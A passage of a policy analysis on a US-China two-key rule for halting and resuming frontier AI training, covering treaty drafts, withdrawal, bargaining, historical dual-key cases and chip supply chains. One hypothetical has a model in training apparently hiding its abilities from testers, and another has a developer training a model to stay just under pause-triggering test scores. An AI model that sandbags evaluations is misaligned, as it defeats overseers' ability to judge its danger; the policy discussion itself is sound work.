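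Forethought objects that Plan A would leave China much better placed to beat the United States if the deal collapsed and neither side destroyed the data centres, because the plan makes training methods public and lets China's share of computing power grow from 8% to 20%. Kokotajlo intends other countries and companies to catch up, because he thinks it dangerous for a few people to control the best AI. Forethought still judges that Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it would increase the risk of Chinese domination. A two-key halt could keep training methods private and preserve more of the American lead, but Beijing would then get less of the enforced tie that was supposed to attract it to the deal.

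### The price of a signature

Selling a signature, as Singer fears Beijing would, doesn't break the agreement, and the price depends on what each side gains from resuming. Suppose resuming training would be worth $100 billion to the United States and $20 billion to China. Either can prevent it, so they have $120 billion to divide. If they split it equally, each ends up with $60 billion, which means that the United States pays China $40 billion. In general, the side with the larger gain pays half the difference:

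payment = (larger gain − smaller gain) / 2

If China instead expected to lose $30 billion from resumption, the total would fall to $70 billion and the payment would rise to $65 billion. An equal split also assumes that both governments can wait equally long.

The right to leave the agreement limits the price of consent. In the earlier example, delay cost the American side $4 billion a month. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, so Washington would leave rather than pay much more than $48 billion. Finke's four-month notice period would reduce that to $16 billion. The true limit would be higher in both cases, because an American departure could also free China to train without restrictions.

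Tariffs are convenient to bargain with, since governments can adjust them by small amounts and reverse the change later. Chips are already part of such bargaining. In December 2025 Trump announced that American companies could sell high-end AI chips to China if the US government received 25% of the revenue, according to *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), a policy brief from the Washington think tank FDD. Earlier that year, a comment in the ChinaTalk newsletter article *Trump's AI Action Plan* predicted that an administration seeking a trade deal and a visit to Beijing would not push hard for controls on chip-making equipment.

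Washington has since tightened some restrictions, which gives it more to offer. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Restoring access could be a large reward for China signing, but it would also make cheating easier. For every extra million H100s China bought, hiding 1.5% would give it 15,000 secret chips, enough for more than 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

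Trading concessions over Taiwan would be far more dangerous. Beijing might approve a new generation of models if Washington stopped selling weapons to the island. That could weaken Taiwan's defences for decades in exchange for models that would be out of date within a few years. Taiwan also makes the most advanced AI chips, so a change in who controlled it could disrupt the monitoring that the halt depends on.

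The two governments could also trade approvals. Suppose Washington has doubts about a DeepSeek project and Beijing has doubts about an OpenAI project, but each wants its own company to go ahead. They could agree to approve both. Each run would then have two approvals even though one government thought it unsafe, and the rule would work much like national control.

### The veto that Britain gave up

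The United States and Britain agreed to a consent rule for the atomic bomb before either had built one. In 1941 British scientists were ahead in some of the research, and their government responded coolly when President Franklin Roosevelt proposed a joint effort. By early 1943 the American project was far larger, and its leaders had sharply restricted what they told the British. Prime Minister Winston Churchill wanted Britain's access to the research restored.

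Churchill and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. They promised never to use the bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or sharing information about it with other countries. The terms already reflected American strength, because Churchill let Roosevelt decide what share of the post-war commercial benefits would be fair to Britain.

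Britain consented on 4 July 1945, when Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson told a joint committee in Washington that his government agreed to the use of the atomic bomb against Japan. British officials had little influence over the choice of targets or the timing. Churchill later wrote that whether to use the bomb had never been an issue, so the episode doesn't show whether Washington would have respected a refusal.

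Roosevelt had kept the agreement secret from Congress. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain. Senior senators were appalled when they learned of the British veto in 1947, and pressed for its removal while Britain was seeking American economic aid. In January 1948 Britain gave up the veto under an arrangement known as the *modus vivendi*. It also let the United States have all the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo for two years. In return, the United States promised technical cooperation in nine areas, but this proved disappointing.

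The United States got rid of Britain's veto without having to cheat, by waiting until Britain needed other things more. Britain had no bomb until 1952, so before then it couldn't have answered a violation by using or threatening to use one. It also had no physical lock on the American weapons of the kind later used on the Thor missiles, which needed a key from each government.

China's position would be much stronger. If the United States ignored its refusal, China's own frontier developers could start training again. China could also restrict exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. Its position would weaken if a long halt left it with a tenth of America's computing power and dependent on the United States for chips. The United States might then offer to restore the chip supply if China surrendered its key.

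American senators objected to a veto held by a wartime ally that had never used it to block anything. Senators today would find it harder to accept a veto held by a rival, China, that was holding up an American company. A treaty ratified by the Senate would at least avoid the shock of discovering a secret promise, but later senators could still press the president to withdraw.

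## What happens when one government changes its assessment

A government can change its assessment at any time, such as after a test result, an accident or an election, but under a two-key rule that assessment counts only when there is a decision to make. Because the rule requires both governments to agree, a disagreement leaves training as it is, whether stopped or running.

### When only one government thinks training is safe

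Suppose that five years into a halt, American officials conclude that developers could safely train models with 10²⁵ FLOP. Chinese officials have read the same research and disagree, so the limit doesn't change. The US government can argue, offer something in return, ask for an exemption or give notice that it is leaving the agreement, but it can't make the Chinese government reconsider by any particular date.

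The only general review scheduled in the draft by Scher and colleagues is a conference of all members, which the Executive Council must hold three years after the agreement takes effect and every three years after that. The conference assesses how well the agreement is working but cannot change a limit. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, a training run at the limit would become equivalent to one 27 times larger in the three years between conferences, so both governments' assessments could be badly out of date.

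Honest governments can disagree about the same evidence because they started from different beliefs. Suppose Washington puts the odds that the larger runs are safe at 9 to 1, and Beijing puts them at 1 to 1. Joint tests then give a result that is ten times as likely if the runs are safe as if they are dangerous. Washington's odds rise to 90 to 1 and Beijing's to 10 to 1. If each government requires 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, Washington now approves and Beijing refuses. A second, independent result of the same strength would raise Beijing's odds to 100 to 1, and it would approve too.

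More testing can therefore end this kind of split, though it may take a while. If Beijing wanted 99.99% confidence, it would need four good results. Testing would not help if Beijing's objection had nothing to do with safety.

### When alarm comes after training has resumed

Suppose the two governments have raised the limit to 10²⁵ FLOP, and inspectors from both have approved a run of that size at an American laboratory. The run will take 23 days on 5,000 H100 chips. The Technical Body can ask for copies of the partly trained model, and it shares information about declared runs with both governments. On day 10, Chinese officials see signs that the model is hiding its abilities from testers, but American officials think the signs are harmless.

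Beijing has several options under the draft, and Washington has an answer to each.

| What Beijing could try | Effect on the run | Washington's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withdraw its inspectors' approval | Probably none | The draft requires approval only before training starts |
| Ask the Technical Body to order a pause | The run stops until the Technical Body considers it safe | Veto the order |
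| Ask the Director-General to lower the limit | The run may have to stop for thirty days | Refuse to extend the change, and perhaps veto it at once |
| Begin a formal dispute | None in the meantime | Block any finding by the Council |
| Sabotage or attack the data centre | The run stops, if the attack works | Point out that the run broke no rule |

The dispute procedure is quick by diplomatic standards, requiring Washington to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. But in five days the laboratory would perform about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice what the old limit allowed for a whole run. If the explanation didn't satisfy Beijing, the dispute would go to the Executive Council, where the United States could block a decision because it is a member and the council decides by consensus.

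An emergency cut in the limit would be faster. The Director-General could return the limit to 10²⁴ at once for thirty days, which is longer than the 13 days of training that remained. The laboratory could still save the model and finish training once the higher limit returned. The cut would give the two governments time to examine the model, but if they still disagreed when it ended, the training would go ahead.

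It is also unclear whether Washington would have to wait thirty days. The emergency clause mentions the Council's approval only for keeping a change in force after that, which suggests that nobody can veto the change sooner. But the general veto over the Technical Body's decisions has no exception for emergencies.

Beijing's lawyers might find more help in Article IV, which requires a government that discovers a run above the limit to halt it and lets the run resume only with the Technical Body's approval. Scher and colleagues presumably had forbidden runs in mind. Read literally, the clause could also cover a run that became too large when the Director-General lowered the limit. Beijing could then veto the approval, and a thirty-day cut in the limit would stop the run permanently. Washington's lawyers would reply that the duty to halt ended when the old limit came back.

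As a last resort, Article XII lets members sabotage, seize or destroy AI hardware, but only to prevent development that violates the agreement. Both governments have approved this run, so if Beijing thought the model was about to become uncontrollable, it would have to break the treaty to stop the training.

Either government could use its veto to prevent the training run, but now that the run has begun, the same veto may let one government keep it going over the other's objections. Exempting pause orders from the veto would help Beijing only if the Technical Body shared its alarm.

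### Letting either government stop a run

A different rule would require both governments to agree before training starts and let either one stop it afterwards. Chips that need a new licence from both governments each week would have this effect automatically.

The next table compares three rules for stopping a run. It assumes that each week, each government has a 20% chance of becoming alarmed by a dangerous run and a 2% chance of becoming alarmed by a safe one. It also assumes that the governments reach their views independently and that one that becomes alarmed stays alarmed.

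| Who can stop the run | Chance of stopping a dangerous run within 4 weeks | Chance of stopping a safe run during 12 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either government | 83% | 38% |
| Only the developer's own government | 59% | 22% |
| Only both together | 35% | 5% |

Letting either government stop a run catches far more dangerous runs, but it also interrupts more than a third of safe ones. An interruption usually costs less than a refusal because the laboratory can save its work and continue later. If 100,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, keeping them idle for thirty days costs $144 million. That is a large expense for a laboratory but very small compared with the harm the governments would be trying to prevent.

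The larger problem is that a government could withdraw consent to obstruct its rival. A developer can plan around a refusal that comes before a run starts, but by week eleven it may have promised the model to customers, and the rival government could demand large concessions by threatening to stop the run. A government could also use repeated stops to keep a competitor behind without ever refusing a project outright.

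Negotiators could discourage false alarms by having each stop expire after thirty days unless the government that ordered it produced evidence. They could also make stops apply to both countries. MIRI's draft already lets the Technical Body pause a whole "class of training runs". If Beijing claimed that a training method was dangerous, its own laboratories would have to stop using the method too, so a false alarm would also disrupt China's training. This wouldn't deter Beijing if only American laboratories used the method.

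The rule would also have to cover the partly trained model that a stopped run leaves behind, which may be dangerous even without more training. The agreement would need to specify who keeps the parameters, who may study them and whether the laboratory may use the model.

### The dual key for air strikes in Bosnia

During the war in Bosnia, the United Nations and NATO had a two-key rule for air strikes, under which NATO aircraft could attack from August 1993 only if officials of both organisations agreed. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35* (1999), on the fall of Srebrenica, describes how this worked. The rule applied to action against a danger that was already under way, and the shelling continued when the officials disagreed, so the case is closer to pausing a training run than to starting one.

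The first request for air support came in March 1994, after Bosnian Serb tank fire landed near French peacekeepers at Bihać. The approvals took so long that no aircraft attacked. A month later, after a Serb missile brought down a NATO aircraft near Goražde, the NATO commander said he would no longer approve attacks on small battlefield targets such as tanks. That November, NATO wanted to disable the whole Udbina airfield, from which Serb aircraft had been attacking. The UN agreed only to bombing the runway, so the aircraft on the ground survived.

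In May 1995 the disagreement was inside the UN. Its commander in Bosnia, Rupert Smith, asked for strikes after shells killed 11 people near Sarajevo, and Yasushi Akashi, the UN's senior official in the region, refused. Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali called them to Paris a few days later and told them he expected a single position. Akashi later authorised strikes on 25 and 26 May. Serb forces responded by taking hostages, and more than 400 UN personnel were soon captive or trapped. Akashi then ordered that the safety of UN staff come before their mandate.

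Serb forces overran Srebrenica in July and murdered thousands of men and boys. The Dutch commander there had asked for air support several times. His superiors did not act on the requests, and some may never have reached them.

Many of those involved blame the dual-key procedure. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015) reports that former decision-makers at a conference agreed it was cumbersome and had hampered an effective response. RFE/RL quotes David Harland, a former UN official in Bosnia, as saying that the failure to use air power contributed "very largely" to the fall of Srebrenica. He put the ultimate blame on the UN force's command structure.

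However, the town might have fallen even with a single key. Several of the Dutch requests failed within the UN, before NATO had to decide anything. Hendrickson (2005) adds that NATO members were divided, because Canada, France and Britain had peacekeepers on the ground and feared for their safety. In November 1994, when the UN consulted countries that had supplied troops, nine speakers backed its cautious approach and eight asked why it wasn't doing more. The dual key made it easy for this disagreement to end in inaction, but it didn't cause the disagreement.

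Kofi Annan, who wrote the 1999 report as secretary-general, had run UN peacekeeping during the war. He gives four reasons why he and his colleagues were reluctant to use air power. They thought the UN would seem to have entered the war, they expected humanitarian aid to suffer, and they feared reprisals against peacekeepers. They also worried about losing control after turning the key: "we did not know if we would be able to turn it back". A government asked to approve a training run would have the same worry if it couldn't stop the run later, so a right to stop might make governments more willing to approve training.

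The massacre led NATO and the UN to change the rule. NATO decided in late July to respond to attacks on Goražde with air strikes, and soon extended the policy to other towns. Akashi objected that this made strikes almost automatic. Boutros-Ghali overruled him and gave the UN's key to General Bernard Janvier, the commander of its forces in the region. There were still two keys, but military officers now held both, and the organisations had set out in advance what would justify a strike.

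On 28 August a mortar shell killed 38 people in a Sarajevo market. Janvier was away, so Smith turned the UN's key. Hendrickson writes that the bombing began as soon as the last peacekeepers had left Serb-held territory, where they had been easiest to take hostage. The bombing stopped on 1 September, when Janvier negotiated a ceasefire, and resumed on 5 September after NATO's secretary-general, Willy Claes, pressed him and others to continue.

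For AI, the equivalent would be to list the results that require a pause and let inspectors at the data centre order one. But a developer that knew exactly which test score would trigger a pause could train its model to stay just under it. A UN commander raised a similar problem in 1993, when he wanted to keep his exact criteria secret because armed groups that knew them could attack just below the threshold.

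### When a new leader reverses policy

Requiring both governments' consent gives some protection against a change of leader. If a new American president wanted to resume training at once, China could still refuse. But the president could withdraw the United States from the agreement, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972. It limited their defences against long-range missiles, so that neither could launch a nuclear attack and expect to survive retaliation. It had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. President Bill Clinton left office without deciding to build a national missile defence. George W. Bush had campaigned for one, and in December 2001 he gave notice that the United States would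 leave the treaty.

According to Finke, Bush's explanation was that the treaty hindered protection against terrorists and "rogue" states, and that the world had changed since the Soviet collapse. The collapse was ten years earlier, and Russia had not broken the treaty. The September 2001 attacks had made Americans more afraid, but they did not involve missiles. The biggest change was in the American government's view of which dangers mattered.

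Nobody outside the US government had to agree that the events were extraordinary. Russia called the decision a mistake. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued, arguing that the president needed Congress's consent to leave, and a judge dismissed the case without settling the question. The treaty ended in June 2002.

MIRI's draft copies the treaty's wording on extraordinary events, so a new president could leave in much the same way. Congress might try to prevent this, as it did in 2023 when it passed a law forbidding presidents to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Courts have not tested that law. In China, the legislature formally decides on leaving important treaties, but it doesn't oppose the Communist Party's leaders.

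Russia also had plenty of time to adjust to Bush's decision, because the United States did not install its first new interceptor missile in Alaska until July 2004, two years after the treaty ended. A government with idle data centres could exceed MIRI's training limit within hours of leaving the agreement, so other governments would have little time to respond beyond the notice period.

A government may suspend the agreement without giving notice of withdrawal. When Russia suspended New START three years before it expired, it alleged American violations and stopped the inspections but never formally withdrew. The United States or China could do the same by sending the inspectors home and calling it a suspension.

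### Twelve months to leave, or four

Article XV of MIRI's draft is meant to discourage members from leaving. A departing state must give twelve months' notice and cooperate with inspectors, who certify that it won't be able to develop dangerous AI afterwards. It must also send its advanced chip-making equipment and every chip cluster above the monitored size to places the Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. If the state later seems to be working on superintelligence, the remaining members may use force against it.

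These terms could constrain a small country, but it is hard to see how they would bind the United States, which would have to give up or destroy about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power. A government would leave mainly to train larger models, and if it obeyed Article XV, it would no longer have the computing power to train them.

The departing government would also help supervise its own withdrawal, because the draft doesn't suspend its Council seat during the twelve months. Washington could therefore veto every proposed destination for its chips. The draft would then require the United States to disable them, but only Washington could make that happen. After the year was up, China might be the only Council member left, and it could then make decisions alone for all the remaining parties. The Council's members also fund the Technical Body, which would lose American money just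 when it most needed inspectors.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions didn't stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger measures left out of their draft, including switches that would let each government permanently disable the other's chip clusters. These would deter a government from leaving, but like Plan A's threat to destroy data centres, they would be dangerous under an unpredictable leader.

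Finke's four-month notice period, based on data-centre construction times, has almost the opposite purpose. It is meant to let members leave in time to keep ahead of an outsider. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, since about 72% of the 86 agreements in one survey had longer notice periods.

MIRI's twelve-month withdrawal period gives the remaining members time to disarm a departing member, while Finke's four-month period gives that member time to compete. If the coalition could reliably prevent outsiders from building large data centres, there would be little reason for the shorter period, and Finke would drop the withdrawal clause altogether.

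Another approach is to follow the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which any signatory could end for everyone by giving two years' notice. Japan did so with effect from the end of 1936. If the same rule applied to a halt, a key-holder that gave notice would release itself and its rival on the same day, so it couldn't get a legal head start. The drawback is that one government could end the halt for the whole world.

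### New evidence as a legal reason to leave

If the agreement has no withdrawal clause, a government that wants to leave might appeal to the general law of treaties. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to leave because of a "fundamental change of circumstances", but only if the parties did not foresee the change. The original circumstances must also have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what the treaty still requires them to do.

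Finke thinks a halt might meet these conditions if a country outside it gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. A member that had merely changed its mind about the danger would have a much weaker case. Hungary made a similar argument before the International Court of Justice in 1997, when it tried to escape a treaty on building dams on the Danube partly by citing new knowledge about environmental damage. The court answered that such advances were not completely unforeseen and that the treaty already had ways to take them into account.

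MIRI's draft agreement already has procedures for revising the limits as the science changes. A government that thought new research had made training safe would have to use those procedures, even if its rival kept blocking any revision. No court could force either power to keep its data centres idle, so the law would affect how other countries judged a departure from the agreement more than whether it happened.

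### When a government misstates its assessment

A government could also misstate its assessment. Beijing might believe that an American run was safe but call it dangerous to obtain a concession on chips. Under MIRI's draft, Beijing wouldn't have to give any reason for refusing, so Washington couldn't easily tell a bluff from a sincere refusal.

A false alarm is worthwhile for the government that raises it if

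q × B > t × K

where q is the chance that the other government gives in, B is the value of the concession, t is how many months the refusal lasts, and K is what each month costs the refusing government. If the refusal affects only American laboratories, K is close to zero and almost any bluff is worth trying. Now suppose that refusing a type of run also stops Chinese laboratories from doing it, at a cost of $1 billion a month. A six-month bluff for a concession worth $10 billion, with a 30% chance of success, would gain China $3 billion on average and cost it $6 billion. A government that sincerely feared the run would accept the cost.

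The cost of a delay is less of a deterrent to bluffing for the side that loses less from it. If a delay cost Chinese developers only $0.2 billion a month, the same bluff would cost $1.2 billion and be worth making. But if China bluffed repeatedly, Washington would start ignoring its warnings and might then ignore a true one.

Governments can also exaggerate how safe a run is. American officials who wanted approval for a domestic laboratory could share its good test results with Beijing and withhold the bad ones. Beijing would have some protection against this if its own inspectors had seen the training code and its experts had helped run the tests.

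Unexplained refusals can cause suspicion even when nobody is bluffing. After Serb forces released the UN hostages in June 1995, reports spread that Janvier had promised to end air strikes in return. Claes wrote to Boutros-Ghali asking whether this was true, and Akashi denied it. The later UN investigation found no evidence of such a deal. But Janvier had held three unannounced meetings with the Serb commander that month, and his critics already thought he was too reluctant to use force. A Chinese refusal during a tariff dispute would look just as suspicious, whatever the reason.

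### Ways to handle a split

A government that refused consent could have thirty days to explain what worried it and what would change its mind. It could explain confidentially if its reasons would reveal secrets. An explanation is most useful when someone can act on it. NATO could do little about the UN's fear of seeming to join the war, but commanders were able to move peacekeepers out of reach before the bombing. A dishonest government could still invent a reason, but it would have to defend it in front of experts.

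**Shared tests** are the best remedy for an honest disagreement, particularly if each government says in advance which results would satisfy it. In the earlier example, Beijing could promise to approve after two good results, which would make it awkward to demand a third. The draft would need to change for this to work. Under the current text, the Technical Body's officials run the tests and "may" give member states a summary, which is unlikely to persuade a government to reverse its position.

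**Outside review.** An independent panel could judge whether the evidence supported a refusal. If the panel could overrule a government, training could resume without both countries' consent. Alternatively, a refusal the panel found unsupported could lapse after six months unless the country's leader publicly renewed it. Each government would keep its veto, but its leader would find it harder to leave responsibility for the refusal with officials. The panel's members might also disagree with each other, as the countries with troops in Bosnia did.

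The two governments could vote on the limits every six months, with each required to answer yes or no. Neither could then keep its position unstated, and a new leader could change policy without leaving the agreement. Like an expiry date, a fixed schedule would attract lobbyists, and an official who needed more time might vote no to be safe. Tying the votes to test results would reduce these cautious votes, because officials would have new evidence to consider each time.

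Finke expects governments to raise the limit gradually. If they doubled it every six months, they would get from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP in about two years, and could test the new models before each further increase. A doubtful government could accept one doubling much more easily than a tenfold increase.

Trial increases would be safer still if they expired. MIRI's draft makes an emergency cut temporary and an increase permanent. Negotiators could reverse this, so that a cut stayed in force until both governments lifted it and an increase lapsed after a year unless both renewed it. An alarmed government could then return to the old limit without its rival's agreement. However, models trained under the higher limit would still exist, and their developers would still know how to make them.

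Small increases in the FLOP limit may also have a larger effect than expected because algorithms improve too. If the governments raised the limit tenfold over two years while algorithms improved threefold a year, the ninefold gain from algorithms would make the effect equal to that of a ninetyfold increase. The governments would have to raise the limit in smaller steps unless the restrictions on research were slowing these improvements.

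## Whether other states would comply

A two-key rule can keep frontier training stopped only if other countries stop too. Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states, even reluctant ones. They expect most governments to join once they understand the danger. The two powers would use their influence to persuade the rest, offer them security and access to AI infrastructure, and impose sanctions if those measures failed. No government has faced such a choice, so the evidence comes mainly from nuclear history and the trade in AI chips.

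### What a state outside the agreement would face

Article VI of MIRI's draft treaty would normally bar members from selling AI chips, or the machines that make them, to anyone outside the agreement. Members would also need the Technical Body's authorisation to sell outsiders any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better. Factories introduced that technology around 2011 and still use it to make chips for cars and household electronics, so the embargo could hurt industries that have little to do with AI. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips over the internet, though Scher and colleagues suggest ending that access too if necessary.

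Article XII lets a member act against any state, inside or outside the agreement, when it has credible evidence that the state is working towards superintelligence in violation of the draft's rules, or is about to. The member should normally begin with sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, it may sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It must limit harm to civilians, explain its actions publicly and stop once the threat has ended, and it may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government.

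The attacker doesn't need the Executive Council's permission. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, but since it decides by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

The trigger is also broader than "superintelligence" suggests, because Article II presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build it. That presumption would cover a company in a non-member country that trained a translation model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than DeepSeek used to train V3.

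Members would promise not to treat such attacks as aggression. The country attacked would not have made that promise, and under the general law of treaties an agreement can't impose duties on a state that hasn't consented to it. Scher and colleagues appeal instead to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and many governments would be hard to persuade that a training run is one. The threat of attack would also be much less believable against Russia, India or France, which have nuclear weapons, than against a small country without them.

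MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat countries that seek dangerous technology. Sabotage has repeatedly set back Iran's nuclear programme, but North Korea built its bomb despite severe sanctions. India, Pakistan and Israel also acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty can count as a success despite these four failures, but Scher and colleagues believe that a single failure to prevent superintelligence could be as bad as a nuclear war.

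Nuclear history supports having both powers in the coalition. Petrovics (2026) argues that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons are more likely to succeed when the superpowers cooperate, and that an arms race between them encourages other states to arm. By the same reasoning, a dispute between the US and China could weaken their influence over other states.

### How many members the halt needs

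A week after publishing the draft, MIRI argued in *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* (2025) that the halt could work without every country. Countries outside the agreement could still cause problems by hiring researchers from member states, finding algorithms that need fewer chips, or hosting a member's secret project. Their companies might also undercut members' companies by spending less on safety. MIRI proposed that members ban imports of AI services from these countries and make it illegal for their own citizens to assist banned research anywhere, and that richer members help poorer ones with the costs of joining.

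Sanctions might not discourage everyone. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) expects some powerful actors to want superintelligence so much that nothing would deter them, and concludes that the coalition must make it impossible for anyone to build superintelligence unsafely. In practice, this means preventing those actors from getting chips.

MIRI thinks an outside country would find it virtually impossible to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware if the coalition included the United States, China "and their close allies". The allies matter because neither the United States nor China makes everything an advanced chip needs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) places the main supply chain in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item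 that nuclear suppliers control. The halt could therefore work without most governments, but it would need these suppliers and any country that already had a large stock of chips.

### Leverage in the chip supply chain

The market shares in this table date from 2025.

| Place | What it controls | What it could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan | TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips | Sell finished chips to outsiders until its parts and materials ran out |
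| Netherlands | ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits | Refuse machines to a key-holder, or sell them to an outsider |
| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung share most of the market for high-bandwidth memory with America's Micron | Withhold memory; Samsung can also make advanced processors |
| Japan | Chemicals such as photoresist, the light-sensitive coating for silicon, and machines that apply it | Slow down factories in Taiwan and South Korea |
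| Gulf states | Large data centres, though not the production of their chips | Keep running the chips already there |

An outsider that wanted its own chip industry would need every step of the supply chain, so one supplier that kept to the embargo could block it. If Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan each had an independent 20% chance of breaking the embargo, the chance that at least one did would be 59%, but the chance that all four did would be only 0.16%. However, Taiwan already has working factories full of Dutch and Japanese machines, so it could supply outsiders with chips for some time without anyone else's help.

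China also depends on some of these countries. Cambridge University's Bennett School (2026) reports that Germany and South Korea purified about 69% of the silicon for China, although China is the largest source of the raw material. A supplier could use such dependence to demand better terms before joining.

The Gulf states have leverage because they possess chips. Abu Dhabi's Stargate data centre was under construction in late 2025 (Chatham House, *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, 2026). Its developers announced a capacity of one gigawatt, enough to power about 670,000 H100s by the estimate used earlier, which together could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under two days. Belfield warned that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent limits on their access to chips. If they broke with the coalition, they couldn't replace the chips they have, but they might not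 need to for several years.

Belfield thinks an embargo works partly because chips quickly become obsolete, so a country that can't buy new ones falls behind. A halt would weaken this effect. MIRI's draft restricts research into more powerful chips, so old chips would stay competitive for longer, although they would still wear out.

Many governments have already tied their AI plans to one of the two powers. Israel and Qatar, for example, joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition to secure the AI supply chain, in January 2026, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon*. Chatham House calls deliberate alignment with the United States or China the most coherent course for many middle powers. Governments that align this way would probably follow their patron into a halt. However, Pax Silica's members joined to take part in AI's growth, and a halt would require them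 to give up some of it.

A joint refusal would be harder to overcome than one state's refusal. Brookings judges that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others together have enough capital, talent and industry to keep meaningful control over their own technology. Washington and Beijing could pressure one of them easily enough, but sanctions on all of them would cut off the suppliers that the embargo relies on.

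### Taiwan

Taiwan is the hardest case because the halt depends on its chip factories, and Beijing regards it as part of China. Few governments recognise Taiwan as a state, and China would almost certainly refuse to sign a treaty that treated it as one.

If Taiwan stayed out, Article I would forbid it to make AI chips. Members would also stop selling it chip-making machines, which would cut off the main source of chips for the uses the treaty allows. China could claim that its own signature covered Taiwan, but Taiwan would reject this claim because it would give China a legal argument for sending inspectors into TSMC's factories.

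Scher and colleagues propose copying Taiwan's arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries use nuclear material peacefully. They write that Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Under a halt, Taiwan would likewise declare that it accepted the rules and open its factories to inspection without signing the halt treaty.

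The nuclear arrangement dates from 1971, the year the government in Taipei lost China's seat at the United Nations, and it has survived every crisis between Taiwan and China since. Taiwan still worked secretly towards a bomb. The United States ended that work in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left the country. American intelligence and Taiwan's dependence on American protection therefore both supported the inspections.

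Chip inspections would require more from Taipei and Beijing than nuclear inspections, because Taiwan's chip factories supply most of the world's AI developers, whereas Taiwan has never been a major exporter of nuclear material. Beijing would want proof that TSMC wasn't diverting chips to the United States, but Taipei would be very unlikely to admit Chinese officials. Both might accept inspectors from third countries, who would have to count finished chips without revealing how TSMC makes them.

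Article XII adds a danger that the nuclear arrangement doesn't have. If China said it had evidence of a forbidden project in Taiwan, it could present an attack on a data centre or chip factory there as enforcement. The draft prohibits annexation, but China could probably block any finding by the Council that the attack was unjustified. A separate agreement on Taiwan would need to rule out force under Article XII, or at least require American consent first. Taipei might still worry that Washington would give that consent in exchange for trade concessions from Beijing.

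### What American allies would give up

Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea would have to stop training above the limit and move large chip clusters into monitored sites. Chinese inspectors could refuse their mid-sized projects. In return, these countries would keep access to chips and existing models, and would have some assurance that neither superpower was secretly developing more advanced AI.

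Other states may not trust the offer of permanent access to American models, because Washington barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models in June 2026. Germany's interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, responded that countries that didn't help to shape AI could "very quickly end up among the victims" (Kaufmann, 2026, *Europe races to close AI gap with the US*). German and French research institutes were already preparing a joint AI centre. If Washington can cut off its allies at a few days' notice, a promise of access is a weak reason for them to give up building their own models.

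If the United States and China agreed to resume frontier training, an ally such as Japan could keep the old limit at home, because the treaty would permit larger runs without requiring them. But Japan would have no legal way to stop those runs in California or Zhejiang, since Article XII covers only violations. Leaving the agreement wouldn't remove the danger, and under the withdrawal terms Japan would lose its advanced chips and chip-making equipment.

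Allies that supply chip-makers would have one practical way to object to resumption. The draft lets members sell chip-making machines to one another only if the Executive Council approves, but it doesn't oblige anyone to sell. The Dutch government could therefore block exports of new ASML machines until it was satisfied that resumption was safe. This might slow the growth of training over several years, but it wouldn't prevent American and Chinese companies from starting the next training run on chips they already had.

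The reverse disagreement would strain alliances too. If Britain thought a medical project was safe and Washington refused consent to put pressure on Beijing, British patients would be among those harmed by an American bargaining tactic. Washington might also accept strict limits on European developers in exchange for China's signature. Allies need to believe that the United States will consider their interests when it gives or refuses consent, and the draft gives them no way to check.

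Forethought discusses a stronger guarantee for a different bargain, in which allies supply chips in exchange for access to frontier AI. The allies would get switches that could destroy American data centres if the United States broke its promise. During a halt, an ally with such a switch would in effect have a third veto, because it could threaten to destroy the data centres if the United States resumed training without its consent. American officials would object to this for the same reason they would object to a Chinese veto, though perhaps less strongly.

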